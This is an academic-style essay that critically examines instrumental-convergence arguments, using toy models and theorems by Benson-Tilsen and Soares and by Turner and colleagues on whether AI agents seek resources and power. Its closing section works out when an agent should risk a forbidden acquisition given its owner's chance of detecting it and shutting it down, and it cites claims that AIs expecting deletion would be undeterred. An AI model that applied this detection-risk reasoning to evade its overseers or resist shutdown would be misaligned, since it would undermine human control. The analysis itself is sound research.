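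On the usual account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable than some baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult. Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, reject all three baselines they find in the literature. Sharadin also works through three, using the example of an academic called Artie.

One possible baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and the committee will appoint him if he does nothing and reject him if he does anything, even send a polite enquiry. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but by this standard it doesn't promote his goal, because it can't make the job more likely than it would be if he did nothing.

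Another baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't perform the action. Artie can now write to the head of department, the dean or the president. The head and the dean would each give him the job, and the president would refuse it. If he didn't write to the head, he would write to the dean. Writing to the head therefore doesn't raise his probability of getting the job, so it doesn't count as promoting his goal on this baseline, even though it is certain to achieve it. But Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, defends the probabilistic account against cases in which the agent is certain to get what it wants.

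This second baseline is close to the one in the net-value formula, because an ideal agent that didn't carry out its best plan would carry out its next best. Writing to the head has a net value of zero, since Artie loses nothing by writing to the dean instead. Zero correctly measures how much depends on his choice, but the letter is still useful to him.

A third option is to set the baseline at the probability just before the agent acts. Artie has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure, and a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically, which would give him a 75% chance. There is also a 2% chance that he will never publish, which would leave him almost no chance. Before he decides, his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing sporadically lowers it to 75%, so it counts as a setback, even though it is far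 better for him than publishing nothing. The baseline is too high because it already includes the good choice he will probably make. *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (Sharadin and Dellsén, 2019) gives a starker example with a marathon runner. Sporadic training gives him a 20% chance of finishing and no training gives him 0.1%, but sporadic training still counts as a setback because his chance before he chose was about 86%.

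### Acquiring resources rather than doing what?

Sharadin and Dellsén's remedy is to stop looking for a single baseline and name the alternative each time. On their contrastive approach, in its simplest form,

*φ*-ing rather than *ψ*-ing promotes *G* if and only if P(*G* | *φ*) > P(*G* | *ψ*)

Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. When people say that something helps without naming an alternative, the conversation usually makes clear which one they mean.

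Probability alone is a poor measure for goals that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree, such as making as many units as possible. Sharadin and Dellsén therefore use expected fit, the probability-weighted average of how well each possible outcome matches the goal. If we measure fit in the workshop by units made, getting the machine in 20 hours promotes the goal compared with carrying on without it, because it leads to 160 units rather than 100. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, and it gives net value if we require the alternative to be the best one available.

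Sharadin then asks what happens to the claim about extreme resources once we have to name the alternative. He starts with a deliberately silly argument about a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, so he has an instrumental reason to eat people rather than poison. This is cause for alarm only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

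The same is true of resources. If the alternative is to acquire none, then acquiring extreme amounts promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between extreme amounts and nothing. Sharadin points out that we could prevent this by guaranteeing agents a basic income. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, a reason to prefer extreme amounts would be dangerous in many situations, but Sharadin thinks most agents need not have one. Somebody who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and somebody who wants to belong to the middle class would be worse off with extreme wealth. Sharadin concludes that no version of the claim is both true and dangerous.

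The gum example compares having a dollar with having a million, but Sharadin's claim is about *acting to acquire* resources. His case is even stronger when the million still has to be acquired, because a person who sets out to make a million dollars before buying gum won't buy the gum right now.

Sharadin's examples don't settle how many goals are like this, though. Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, so a few modest goals can't refute it. Sharadin knows this and says that such goals cover a very wide range, and that nobody has given a reason to think most possible goals are open-ended, like Bostrom's example of calculating the digits of pi. He is right that nobody has shown open-ended goals to be the majority, but that doesn't show that their share is small.

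Whether acquiring resources promotes a goal depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, Elson says that we promote an outcome when we make it more likely than it would have been if we had done "something (anything) else", and accepts that this "makes promotion easy and reasons cheap". If an action has to beat only one alternative, then acquiring extreme resources promotes almost every goal, because the agent could nearly always do something worse. Getting the second machine in 60 hours would promote the workshop's goal, since the agent could have burned the workshop down. On this reading, the claim about resources is true but useless for predicting what an agent will do. Sharadin takes Elson to require that an action beat every alternative, and expects that the pursuit of extreme resources will rarely do so. That reading would make the claim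 useful for prediction, but it needs an argument that acquisition beats everything else the agent could do.

Sharadin also thinks that instrumental reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak even where they exist. He describes his companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), as arguing that such reasons may be as weak as a reason can be. A weak reason is still enough to act on if nothing competes with it. If getting the second machine takes 49 hours, the agent makes 102 units instead of 100, so an expected-utility maximiser with only those two options will get the machine. But a weak reason is easy to outweigh, so the agent's other options matter a great deal.

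### A better use of the same time

Suppose the agent could spend 10 idle hours tuning its old machine, which would then make 1.9 units an hour. Suppose also that the workshop's wiring can't power a tuned machine and a second machine at once, so the agent has to choose one option.

| Plan | Idle hours | Units an hour afterwards | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Get the second machine | 20 | 2 | 160 |
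| Tune the old machine | 10 | 1.9 | 171 |
| Receive the second machine as a gift | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| Do both, with better wiring | 30 | 2.9 | 203 |

Getting the machine still yields 60 units more than carrying on, but its net value is now −11 because the best alternative is tuning. Neither the machine nor the time needed to get it has changed. The agent would still be glad to receive the machine as a gift, since it would then produce 200 units, compared with 171 from tuning.

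With better wiring, the agent could both tune the old machine and get the second one, and would make 203 units. Getting the second machine would then have a net value of 32 compared with tuning alone. So a critic of resource-seeking who points out that an agent has something better to do must also show that this competes with acquiring resources for something scarce, often time. Otherwise the agent may be able to do both. If the agent had more than about 21 hours but fewer than 68, it would do best to tune the old machine and not get the second one, however good the wiring was.

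### Goals that are already within reach

So far the agent has wanted as many units as possible. Suppose instead that it only wants to have 80 units by the deadline. Its old machine can make them in 80 hours, so even a free second machine adds nothing. If the agent spends 20 hours getting one, it will still reach 80 units. If it spends 60 hours, it will finish just in time, and if it spends any longer, it will fail. The second machine's gross value is zero, so this goal is an exception to both the weak thesis and the claim that agents will pursue resources.

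The old machine's reliability matters, because a free spare would be worth having as insurance if the old one might break down. The target also matters. An agent that needs 150 units will certainly fail if it carries on with one machine as it is, and certainly succeed if it gets another within 25 hours. Getting another machine therefore promotes its goal compared with carrying on, but not compared with tuning, which yields 171 units and so also meets the target.

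Tarsney describes a similar difference between agents. Those that are "easy to please" find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so they mainly want the power to prevent a few bad ones. Those that are "hard to please" find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible, so they want the power to make a few excellent ones more likely. Tarsney uses the contrast to show that we sometimes can't tell which of two positions an unknown agent would choose. The contrast also affects how much an agent will give up for resources. An agent that needs 80 units and is nearly sure of getting them would give up very little for a second machine, while an agent that needs 150 and has no other way of making them might give up almost anything else.

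### Goals for which delay is a loss

In Gallow's milk errand, Sia wants only to bring you the milk from the shop as soon as possible, so any time she spends gathering resources first counts against that goal. If she only had to meet a deadline, that time would do no harm as long as she had enough left for the errand.

Sia might still have reason to get something small. Suppose the trip takes 40 minutes on foot and 15 by bicycle. If there is a bicycle in a shed five minutes away, she should fetch it, because you will then have your milk in 20 minutes. If the nearest one is half an hour away, she should walk, because fetching it would take longer than the 25 minutes it saves. A bicycle already at the door would help her in either case, so the example doesn't count against the weak thesis. But it shows that resources she would be glad to have may take longer to get than the whole errand.

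The shortness of Sia's errand matters as much as its urgency. Thorstad quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living human several tumours so that it can run medical trials on all of them, since this is the fastest way to find a cure. The system's goal is as urgent as Sia's, but its task is so long that obtaining all these test subjects saves time. Urgency therefore rules out acquiring resources only when getting them takes more time than it saves, and it may favour very drastic acquisition when the task is large.

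Some agents may care about an activity and not only about its product. Gallow imagines that Sia most desires calculating the digits of pi and must decide whether to continue or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow says we shouldn't rule out that she would rather not take time away from her calculations. If she values the calculating itself, each hour of the break is a loss, and a larger number of digits later may not make up for it. People who discuss this example usually assume instead that she wants as many digits as possible, in which case a break to build more computers may gain her more digits than it loses.

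### Long horizons

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the time spent gathering resources becomes trivial if the agent has long enough to use them. *If Anyone Builds It* compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. The reply works well in the workshop example. If the second machine takes 20 hours to get, getting it beats carrying on without it whenever the agent has more than 40 hours in total. It also beats tuning whenever the agent has more than 210 hours, even if the wiring forces the agent to choose between the two.

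A long horizon can also justify getting many more machines. Suppose the wiring is no obstacle, nobody has thought of tuning, and each further machine takes another 20 idle hours to get and adds 1 unit an hour. With 100 hours, the agent does best to get two more machines and make 180 units. With 1,000 hours, it does best to spend about half of them getting machines. It could then work with 25 machines for the last 520 hours and make 13,000 units, compared with 1,000 if it had kept working with one.

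Sharadin's basic income wouldn't stop this agent from acquiring more. If it were given a second machine and had 100 hours, it would still gain 40 units by spending 20 of those hours on a third machine. The drivers, by contrast, stop for one tank of fuel and then drive on, because more fuel than the journey requires doesn't bring them any closer to their destination.

Sharadin replies that even if extreme resources are more useful to have than moderate ones for open-ended goals, pursuing them is typically harder, takes more organisation and can go wrong in worse ways. He would happily possess many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. This is a good reason not to infer that resources are worth pursuing just because they are useful, but it doesn't show that pursuing them is a mistake. In the workshop, the twentieth machine takes no longer to get than the second, and the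 agent should go on gathering for hundreds of hours. If each machine took twice as long as the one before, it would stop much sooner. Whether Sharadin's reply succeeds therefore depends on how fast the difficulty rises with the amount of resources.

A long horizon doesn't help an agent that cares little about the distant future. Formal models often represent this by multiplying the value of whatever happens *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Thorstad quotes a conjecture by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues that, when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to seek power "by accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents". He notes that they offer no extended argument for it.

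The workshop shows why the condition on γ is needed. Suppose the agent can work forever and discounts by the hour. Carrying on is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and getting the second machine in 20 hours is worth 2γ²⁰/(1 − γ). Getting the machine is better only if γ²⁰ is more than one half, so γ must be above about 0.966. An agent with a γ of 0.95 should carry on with one machine, even though it has unlimited time to use a second. To prefer the second machine to tuning, it would need a γ above about 0.995. The relevant horizon is therefore how far ahead the agent cares about results, which may be much shorter than the time it will exist.

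At the other extreme, an agent with no deadline and no discounting may never start work. If it wants the highest possible output per hour in the long run, it would always do better to get one more machine first, however many it has, and if it always follows this reasoning, it makes nothing. It will stop acquiring machines and start work only if its time, its patience or the supply of machines is limited.

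The long-horizon reply therefore applies to goals for which more is always better and later results count for nearly as much as early ones, if the agent's horizon is much longer than the time needed to acquire the resources. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible within a thousand years is such a goal. The reply doesn't apply to buying gum now, fetching milk, belonging to the middle class or making 80 units on a machine that will make 100 anyway.

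A result of Gallow's gives the reply some support even when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Each day the agent, Sia, can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. If we draw her desires at random, she will probably wait on the first day, because her favourite prize is probably a later one. With five equally promising prizes, the chance that she waits is four in five. But waiting for a prize isn't the same as gathering resources, and Gallow warns against treating a preference for having more choices later as a preference for power. The result also depends on drawing desires without favouring early or late prizes. If most of the goals people actually give machines resemble the milk errand, we can infer little about those machines from the result.

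Tarsney concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without seeking it were already very good or the costs of seeking it were very high. Good prospects make the second term of the net-value formula large, and high costs make the first term small. Tarsney adds that in a world like the present one, seeking power usually means giving up other attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

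The workshop makes acquisition look less attractive than it sometimes is. Its machines make only the product, so having 24 of them doesn't help the agent find the 25th faster, and all work stops during each search. An agent would lose less time on each addition if its existing resources helped it get more, or if it could gather them while its other work continued.

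## Formal models in which acquisition pays for itself

In the workshop, the only drawback of getting a second machine is idle time. An agent that could fetch machines without interrupting its work or using anything up would have no reason to stop at one. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in roughly this position mathematically. It aims to formalize Omohundro's argument about drives and to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to leave humans alone. Unlike Omohundro's argument, its theorems include a condition about cost. The proofs appear under the heading "Inexpensive Resources are Consumed", so it matters what counts as inexpensive.

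### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state from its current state and the action taken there.

The agent also has a set of resources, and at each step it can allocate some of them to regions. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. A further rule, Tᴿ(Rᵢ, *a*, *s*), gives the resources the agent gets back from region *i* if it allocates Rᵢ and takes action *a* while the region is in state *s*. An action can therefore use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent keeps whatever it doesn't allocate. Resources here can include a technology that makes new actions possible.

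A strategy lists the agent's actions and allocations until it halts everywhere. Its value depends only on the state in which it leaves the universe:

U = Σ Uᵢ(final state of region *i*)

The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest U. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Suppose it wants to light as many streets as possible in a town and doesn't care what happens to a nearby desert. Anything it does in the desert is then purely a means to lighting the town.

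| Term | Condition | Example in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | Nothing new comes back: Tᴿ ⊆ Rᵢ | Burying a lamp |
| Action that preserves resources | Everything allocated comes back: Tᴿ ⊇ Rᵢ | Taking a shovel out and bringing it home |
| Cheap lunch | Every action preserves resources, and at least one is not null | Digging up gold and bringing home the gold and the shovel |
| Free lunch | A cheap lunch that needs no resources | Picking up gold by hand |
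| Compatible cheap lunch | It needs only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves over | Digging while nobody in town needs the shovel |

### What the theorems assume and prove

**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

To see why, take an optimal strategy that does nothing useful in the desert and add the cheap lunch to it. After each step, the agent gets back everything it sent to the desert, so it always has at least the resources it would have had otherwise. It can therefore do the same things in the town, which ends up in the same state. U doesn't depend on the desert, so it is unchanged.

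A compatible cheap lunch therefore can't make the agent worse off, but it may not make the agent better off. For example, if every street already has a lamp, the agent has no reason to prefer digging to not digging.

**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose a plan *b* for those regions would achieve more than this,

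U(*b*) > *u*

and a compatible cheap lunch *c* in region *i* would supply the extra resources that *b* needs, in time for it to use them. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The proof compares two strategies. Let *d* be the strategy of carrying out *b* and *c* together, and let *v* be the constant utility of region *i*. The agent can carry out *d* because *c* supplies what *b* needs and takes nothing that *b* is using. So

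U(*d*) = U(*b*) + *v* > *u* + *v*

Let *e* be any strategy with only null actions in region *i*. Those actions bring back nothing the agent didn't put in, so the agent could carry out the rest of *e* without using region *i*. The rest of *e* therefore achieves at most *u*, and U(*e*) ≤ *u* + *v*. This is less than U(*d*), so *e* isn't optimal.

**Theorem 3** allows the agent to care about region *i* to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of that region. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

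U(*b*) > *u* + Δ

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*. Even the worst possible damage to the region costs the agent less than it gains elsewhere.

Theorem 2 assumes, rather than proves, that taking resources from region *i* has positive net value, and concludes that an ideal agent will take them. Its baseline, *u*, is the best the agent can do while taking nothing from region *i*, though it may take as much as it likes from the other regions. The condition U(*b*) > *u* therefore means that taking resources from region *i* leaves the agent better off on net, provided that *b* and *c* are feasible together.

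In the proof, the cheap lunch only guarantees that the combined plan is feasible. If *b* and *c* were feasible together for some other reason, the same two lines of algebra would give the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are not difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. But the definition of a compatible cheap lunch adds something to the argument, because it describes a kind of acquisition that can't interfere with anything else the agent is doing.

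### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. At each step, it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit in each region. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

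Suppose region *g* contains 0000 and has weight 1, while region *h* contains 1111 and has weight 0. The agent starts with no energy, but burning a bit releases some and takes none. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it must burn two of the bits in *g* to flip the other two, so *g* ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in *h*, it can flip all four in *g*, which then ends with four 1s. Burning *h* is therefore a free lunch with a net value of 2.

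Now let each 1 in *h* be worth *w* to the agent. Burning the whole region loses 4*w*, so Theorem 3 applies when 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or when *w* is below 0.5. If *w* is 0.6, leaving *h* alone is worth 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 and burning it is worth 4. Burning only two of its bits gives three 1s in *g* and leaves two in *h*, for a total of 4.2, so the agent should leave *h* as it found it.

This is an exception to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's remark that their agent, whatever its values, doesn't leave *h* alone. They prove that an agent that gives *h* a positive weight will leave at most one 0 there. So a region that starts with several 0s will change, but one that is already as the agent wants it may not.

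In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects more broadly to the choice of weights. Someone has to set them, and designers would naturally give a high weight to the region where humans live. The agent would then look for efficient ways to move resources into that region. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, but he finds this unsurprising, and it leaves open how an agent with some concern for humanity would behave.

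### A charge for burning bits

A reader of *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online summary of the paper, commented that a toy model can't prove a hypothesis about the world, and that someone would also have to check how sensitive the result is to changes in the model. The reader expected instrumental convergence to appear in a wide class of toy models.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't consider what happens if burning a bit also uses energy. Suppose that burning each bit uses *k* of the one unit of energy it releases. Each bit then yields 1 − *k* units, and a flip still takes a whole unit. With a weight of 0 for *h*, the results are as follows.

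| Charge *k* | Energy left per bit | 1s in *g* if the agent leaves *h* alone | 1s in *g* if it can burn *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the charge *k* is 0.9, burning is no longer worthwhile, because *h* has too few bits to yield a whole unit of energy. Ten bits would yield exactly enough for one flip. As long as *k* is below 1, burning is worthwhile if the region is large enough. At *k* = 1, burning yields no net energy regardless of the region's size, so it is a null action, and the theorems no longer imply that the agent has a reason to touch *h*. If *k* is above 1, burning uses more energy than it releases.

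The timing of the charge also matters. If it were deducted before burning, the agent would need some energy to begin with, so an agent with none could never burn its first bit, even at a very low charge.

The model can account for the energy or materials an agent uses to acquire resources. For these, "inexpensive" means that the agent gets back at least as much as it puts in.

### Time, certainty and other agents

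Time is harder to include because the agent's utility depends only on the final state, and the agent can take as many steps as it likes to get there. In their proofs about the Bit Universe, Benson-Tilsen and Soares improve a strategy by adding actions at the end. In the example without a charge, burning *h* and flipping all of *g* takes five steps, while leaving *h* alone takes three, but the two extra steps don't lower the agent's utility.

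Thorstad restates the model with utility added up over all the steps. This would make slow plans less attractive in general, but it would make no difference here, because an agent can burn a bit in one region and flip a bit in another at the same time. An agent that burns *h* has one 1 in *g* after the second step and two after the third, the same as an agent that leaves *h* alone.

This ability to act everywhere at once seems a more serious idealisation than the lack of a deadline. In the workshop, the agent has to stop production while it fetches a machine. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it could fetch the machine in one region and keep producing in another, because actions compete only for resources, not for the agent's attention.

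We could add time back to the model by treating the workshop's 100 hours as resources. Each hour of production would use up one, and a 20-hour search for a machine would use up 20. The search would then no longer be a cheap lunch, because the hours don't come back. A 60-hour search wouldn't be one either, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the two, although the first has a net value of 60 units and the second has a net value of −20.

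The model also has no chance events. The agent knows exactly what each action will do in each state, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient. If digging carried a small chance of breaking the shovel, it would no longer be guaranteed to preserve resources.

Other agents can appear in the model only as part of a region's rules. People in the desert could run away from the digger or hide their gold if the desert's rules included this. But what happens in the town depends only on the town's state and on what the agent does there, so nobody in the town can respond to the digging. Nobody can take resources that the agent has left unallocated, either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss whether an agent would trade with humans or take what it wants by force, but their comparison doesn't include retaliation of this kind.

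They conclude that anyone who expects a powerful, indifferent agent to leave humans alone must argue that our resources wouldn't be worth the cost of acquiring them. They find this implausible because Earth's biosphere contains so much energy. They are right that this is what must be shown. But their theorems assume that acquisition has no important costs, so they don't help decide whether the argument succeeds.

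### Are solar panels a cheap lunch?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain cheap lunches as actions that "pay for themselves". Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later recover.

This example doesn't meet the paper's own definition of a cheap lunch, which requires every action to preserve resources. Suppose a panel takes 10 units of energy to make and then collects 3 units per step. After four steps of collecting, the project as a whole has gained 2 units. But the first step doesn't preserve resources, because the agent puts in 10 units and gets back a panel but no energy.

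The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the requirement, so it isn't just a slip in the wording. Suppose the town doesn't need the 10 units now but will need them for its street lamps in the next step. The panel project is compatible with the town's plan because it uses only energy the town isn't using at the time, but that energy is gone when the town needs to light its lamps. This can't happen if every action preserves resources.

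We could repair the example in two ways. We could make each time step long enough to cover both making the panel and recovering the energy. The project would then be a single action that returned more than it used, but the town would have to do without the 10 units throughout. Or we could weaken the requirement, so that the project only has to return what the rest of the plan needs before it is needed. Theorem 1 still holds, because the agent can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged.

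Both repairs make opportunity cost matter again. Whether the solar panel is worth making depends on what else the agent could do with the energy used to make it before the panel has returned that energy. Most real acquisition is probably more like making a solar panel than picking up gold by hand, since it ties up resources for a while.

### Theorems about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a different set of theorems about which actions keep an agent's options open. Most later theorems build on these. The model is a Markov decision process and needn't contain any possessions. The agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward in each state it visits, and tries to maximise the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step.

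They describe each option by its visit distribution, which adds up the agent's discounted visits to each state. If γ is 0.5, an agent that arrives in a state at the next step and stays forever has a total of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1, for that state. The option's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's total times its reward.

The theorem about keeping options open compares two actions, *a* and *a*′. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states would make the second set fit inside the first. Suppose the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *a*′. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states each action leads to only by taking that action now. Then, for any reward function, *a* is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states as *a*′ is.

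Imagine an agent at a crossroads. If it goes left, it reaches a valley and stays there. If it goes right, it reaches an island, where it can stay or move permanently to a second island. If we swap the labels of the valley and the first island, the only option on the left becomes one of the options on the right. By the theorem, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going left.

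Now suppose the agent must spend one step at sea before it can choose either island. With γ at 0.5, the option on the left has a total of 1 for the valley, while each option on the right has 0.5 for the sea and 0.5 for an island. Relabelling can move the 1 to another state but can't divide it between two, so the options on the right no longer contain a copy of the option on the left, and the theorem doesn't apply.

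The delay can change which action is best for most goals. There are 12 ways to assign rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0 to the valley, the sea and the two islands.

| Version | Going right is better | Going left is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| One step at sea, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| One step at sea, average reward only (γ = 1) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last row illustrates another of Turner and colleagues' theorems. When γ is 1, they judge a policy by its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards on the way to its final states make no difference. Under suitable conditions, the agent tends to end up in the larger set of possible final states, however long it takes to get there, because delay carries no penalty, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. This theorem applies to many more environments than Turner and colleagues' results for other values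 of γ, which require symmetries they describe as hard to satisfy.

Their paper also contains an example in which the difference between having and getting is unusually clear. It defines the POWER of a state as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the highest discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. POWER is therefore a kind of average gross value. In the example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the first action has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal. Turner and colleagues call seeking POWER a detour in such cases, and they use the example to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

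### What relabelling leaves out

With ordinary inclusion, the agent keeps all its old options and so can't do worse, but a copy of those options doesn't guarantee this. At the crossroads without a sea crossing, for example, an agent rewarded only in the valley loses everything by going right. The theorem counts how many rearranged reward functions favour each action, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent would gain, or how much.

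The count also gives equal weight to all rearrangements, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others. Thorstad objects that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. In his own example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but he thinks it is no accident that they aren't, so the possibility of a swap is no reason to expect him to rob her.

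Thorstad also questions whether counting states is a good way to count options. Suppose we replaced the state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent could move around and count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, it would contain copies of the options outside it, so by the theorem most rearrangements would favour entering it at least as much as avoiding it. Either we could keep a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states were much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines the argument that agents will avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state among many.

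*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that don't choose optimally, including some that learn from experience. This answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but a less capable agent still needs time to reach its new options.

Tarsney thinks that theorems of both kinds give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations, because their assumptions are so specific. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into regions with special rules for resources, and Turner and colleagues assume an agent that maximises discounted rewards from one step to the next.

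In one respect, though, Turner and colleagues' theorem on keeping options open suits our question better than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems. It compares whole courses of action, so the time the agent spends on the way counts if γ is below 1. For the same reason, it rarely applies to acquisition. Suppose an agent can work forever with one machine or spend 20 idle hours getting a second. Every option with a second machine includes those idle hours, so none of them is a relabelled version of working with one machine from the start. We therefore can't use the theorem to rank the two plans and have to compare the actual rewards. If γ is 1, the idle hours drop out of the average, and by Turner and colleagues' other theorem, getting the second machine is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as carrying on with one, however long the search takes.

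## Failure, detection and conflict

So far, the agent in the workshop has been sure of getting its second machine if it takes the time. Real attempts can fail, and some failures are much worse than losing the time spent. Tarsney represents the choice with a decision tree. The agent can stay where it is, or it can take a gamble with probability *p* of an outcome it dislikes and otherwise end up in a more powerful position. If that position extends its options in every direction, almost any agent will take the gamble, as long as *p* is small enough. If the position only adds some options, some agents will accept a risk to reach it and others won't accept any.

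How small *p* has to be depends on three values: *S* for success, *F* for failure and *Q* for the agent's best alternative to trying. The gamble is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *pF*, which is more than *Q* when *p* is below

*p*\* = (*S* − *Q*) / (*S* − *F*)

This is the break-even risk, the highest probability of failure the agent would accept to get the resources, just as there is a maximum number of hours it would spend on them. In the workshop, carrying on yields 100 units and a successful search for the second machine yields 160. If a failed search leaves the agent with nothing, *p*\* is 60/160, or 37.5%. If success would bring only 105 units, *p*\* is 5/105, or about 4.8%.

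The risk that counts as "small enough" in Tarsney's result can therefore differ greatly between agents. In the vaccine laboratory, a larger budget raised one agent's expected utility from 0.55 to 0.70 and another's from 0.994 to 0.996. Suppose that trying to get the budget could burn the laboratory down, and that both agents give this outcome a utility of 0. The first agent should accept a risk of up to 21%, but the second should accept no more than 0.2%, so it would turn down an attempt with a 99.7% chance of success. Even if almost every agent would run some risk for more resources, most might still leave them alone whenever the risk was more than trivial.

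### Losing what one already has

Many failures leave the agent roughly where it started. If the search for a machine takes 20 hours and fails, the agent can go back to its old machine and make 80 units in the remaining time. With *F* at 80, the break-even risk is 60/80, or 75%.

Detection is worse. If the owner discovers an attempt that he has forbidden and switches the agent off, the agent loses the old machine as well as the new one. *F* falls from 80 to 0, and the break-even risk falls from 75% to 37.5%. Most forbidden attempts could go wrong in both ways. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the search simply comes to nothing and a further chance *d* that the owner discovers it. The attempt is then worth

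(0.7 − *d*) × 160 + 0.3 × 80 = 136 − 160*d*

which is more than 100 only if *d* is below 22.5%.

Detection deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose. If it expects its owner to switch it off tomorrow whatever it does, *Q* is 0 and *p*\* is 100%, so it should take any chance of success, however slim. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this point about legal penalties in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. AI systems are now the property of the companies that build them, and a company has good reason to delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system with such goals would expect this even if it behaved well, so the threat of punishment would do very little to deter it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, similarly suggest that AIs would be more likely to seek power in catastrophic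 ways if people constantly destroyed them, replaced them and frustrated their goals.

An owner can therefore discourage an attempt by improving what the agent gets if it doesn't try, as well as by punishing failure. Suppose he offers the agent an upgrade that raises its output to 150 units but can't run alongside a second machine. This lowers the break-even risk from 37.5% to 6.25%. To get the same result by punishment alone, he would have to make failure as bad as losing 800 units. That is impossible if the agent cares only about how many units it makes, because its output can't fall below zero.

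### Repeated attempts

A small risk becomes a large one if the agent runs it often enough. If each attempt has a chance *p* of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that the owner detects at least one of *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 20 attempts at 5% each, this is 64%.

An agent that should accept a 5% risk once shouldn't necessarily accept it twenty times. Suppose it can expect to make 100 units, each success adds 10 to that figure, and it loses everything if detected. The first attempt raises its expected total to 0.95 × 110, or 104.5 units, so the agent should make it. But the gain from each success stays at 10 while the amount at stake keeps growing. After nine successes the agent can expect 190 units, and another attempt is worth 0.95 × 200, also 190, so it has no reason to continue. There is a 37% chance that its owner will detect it before it reaches that point.

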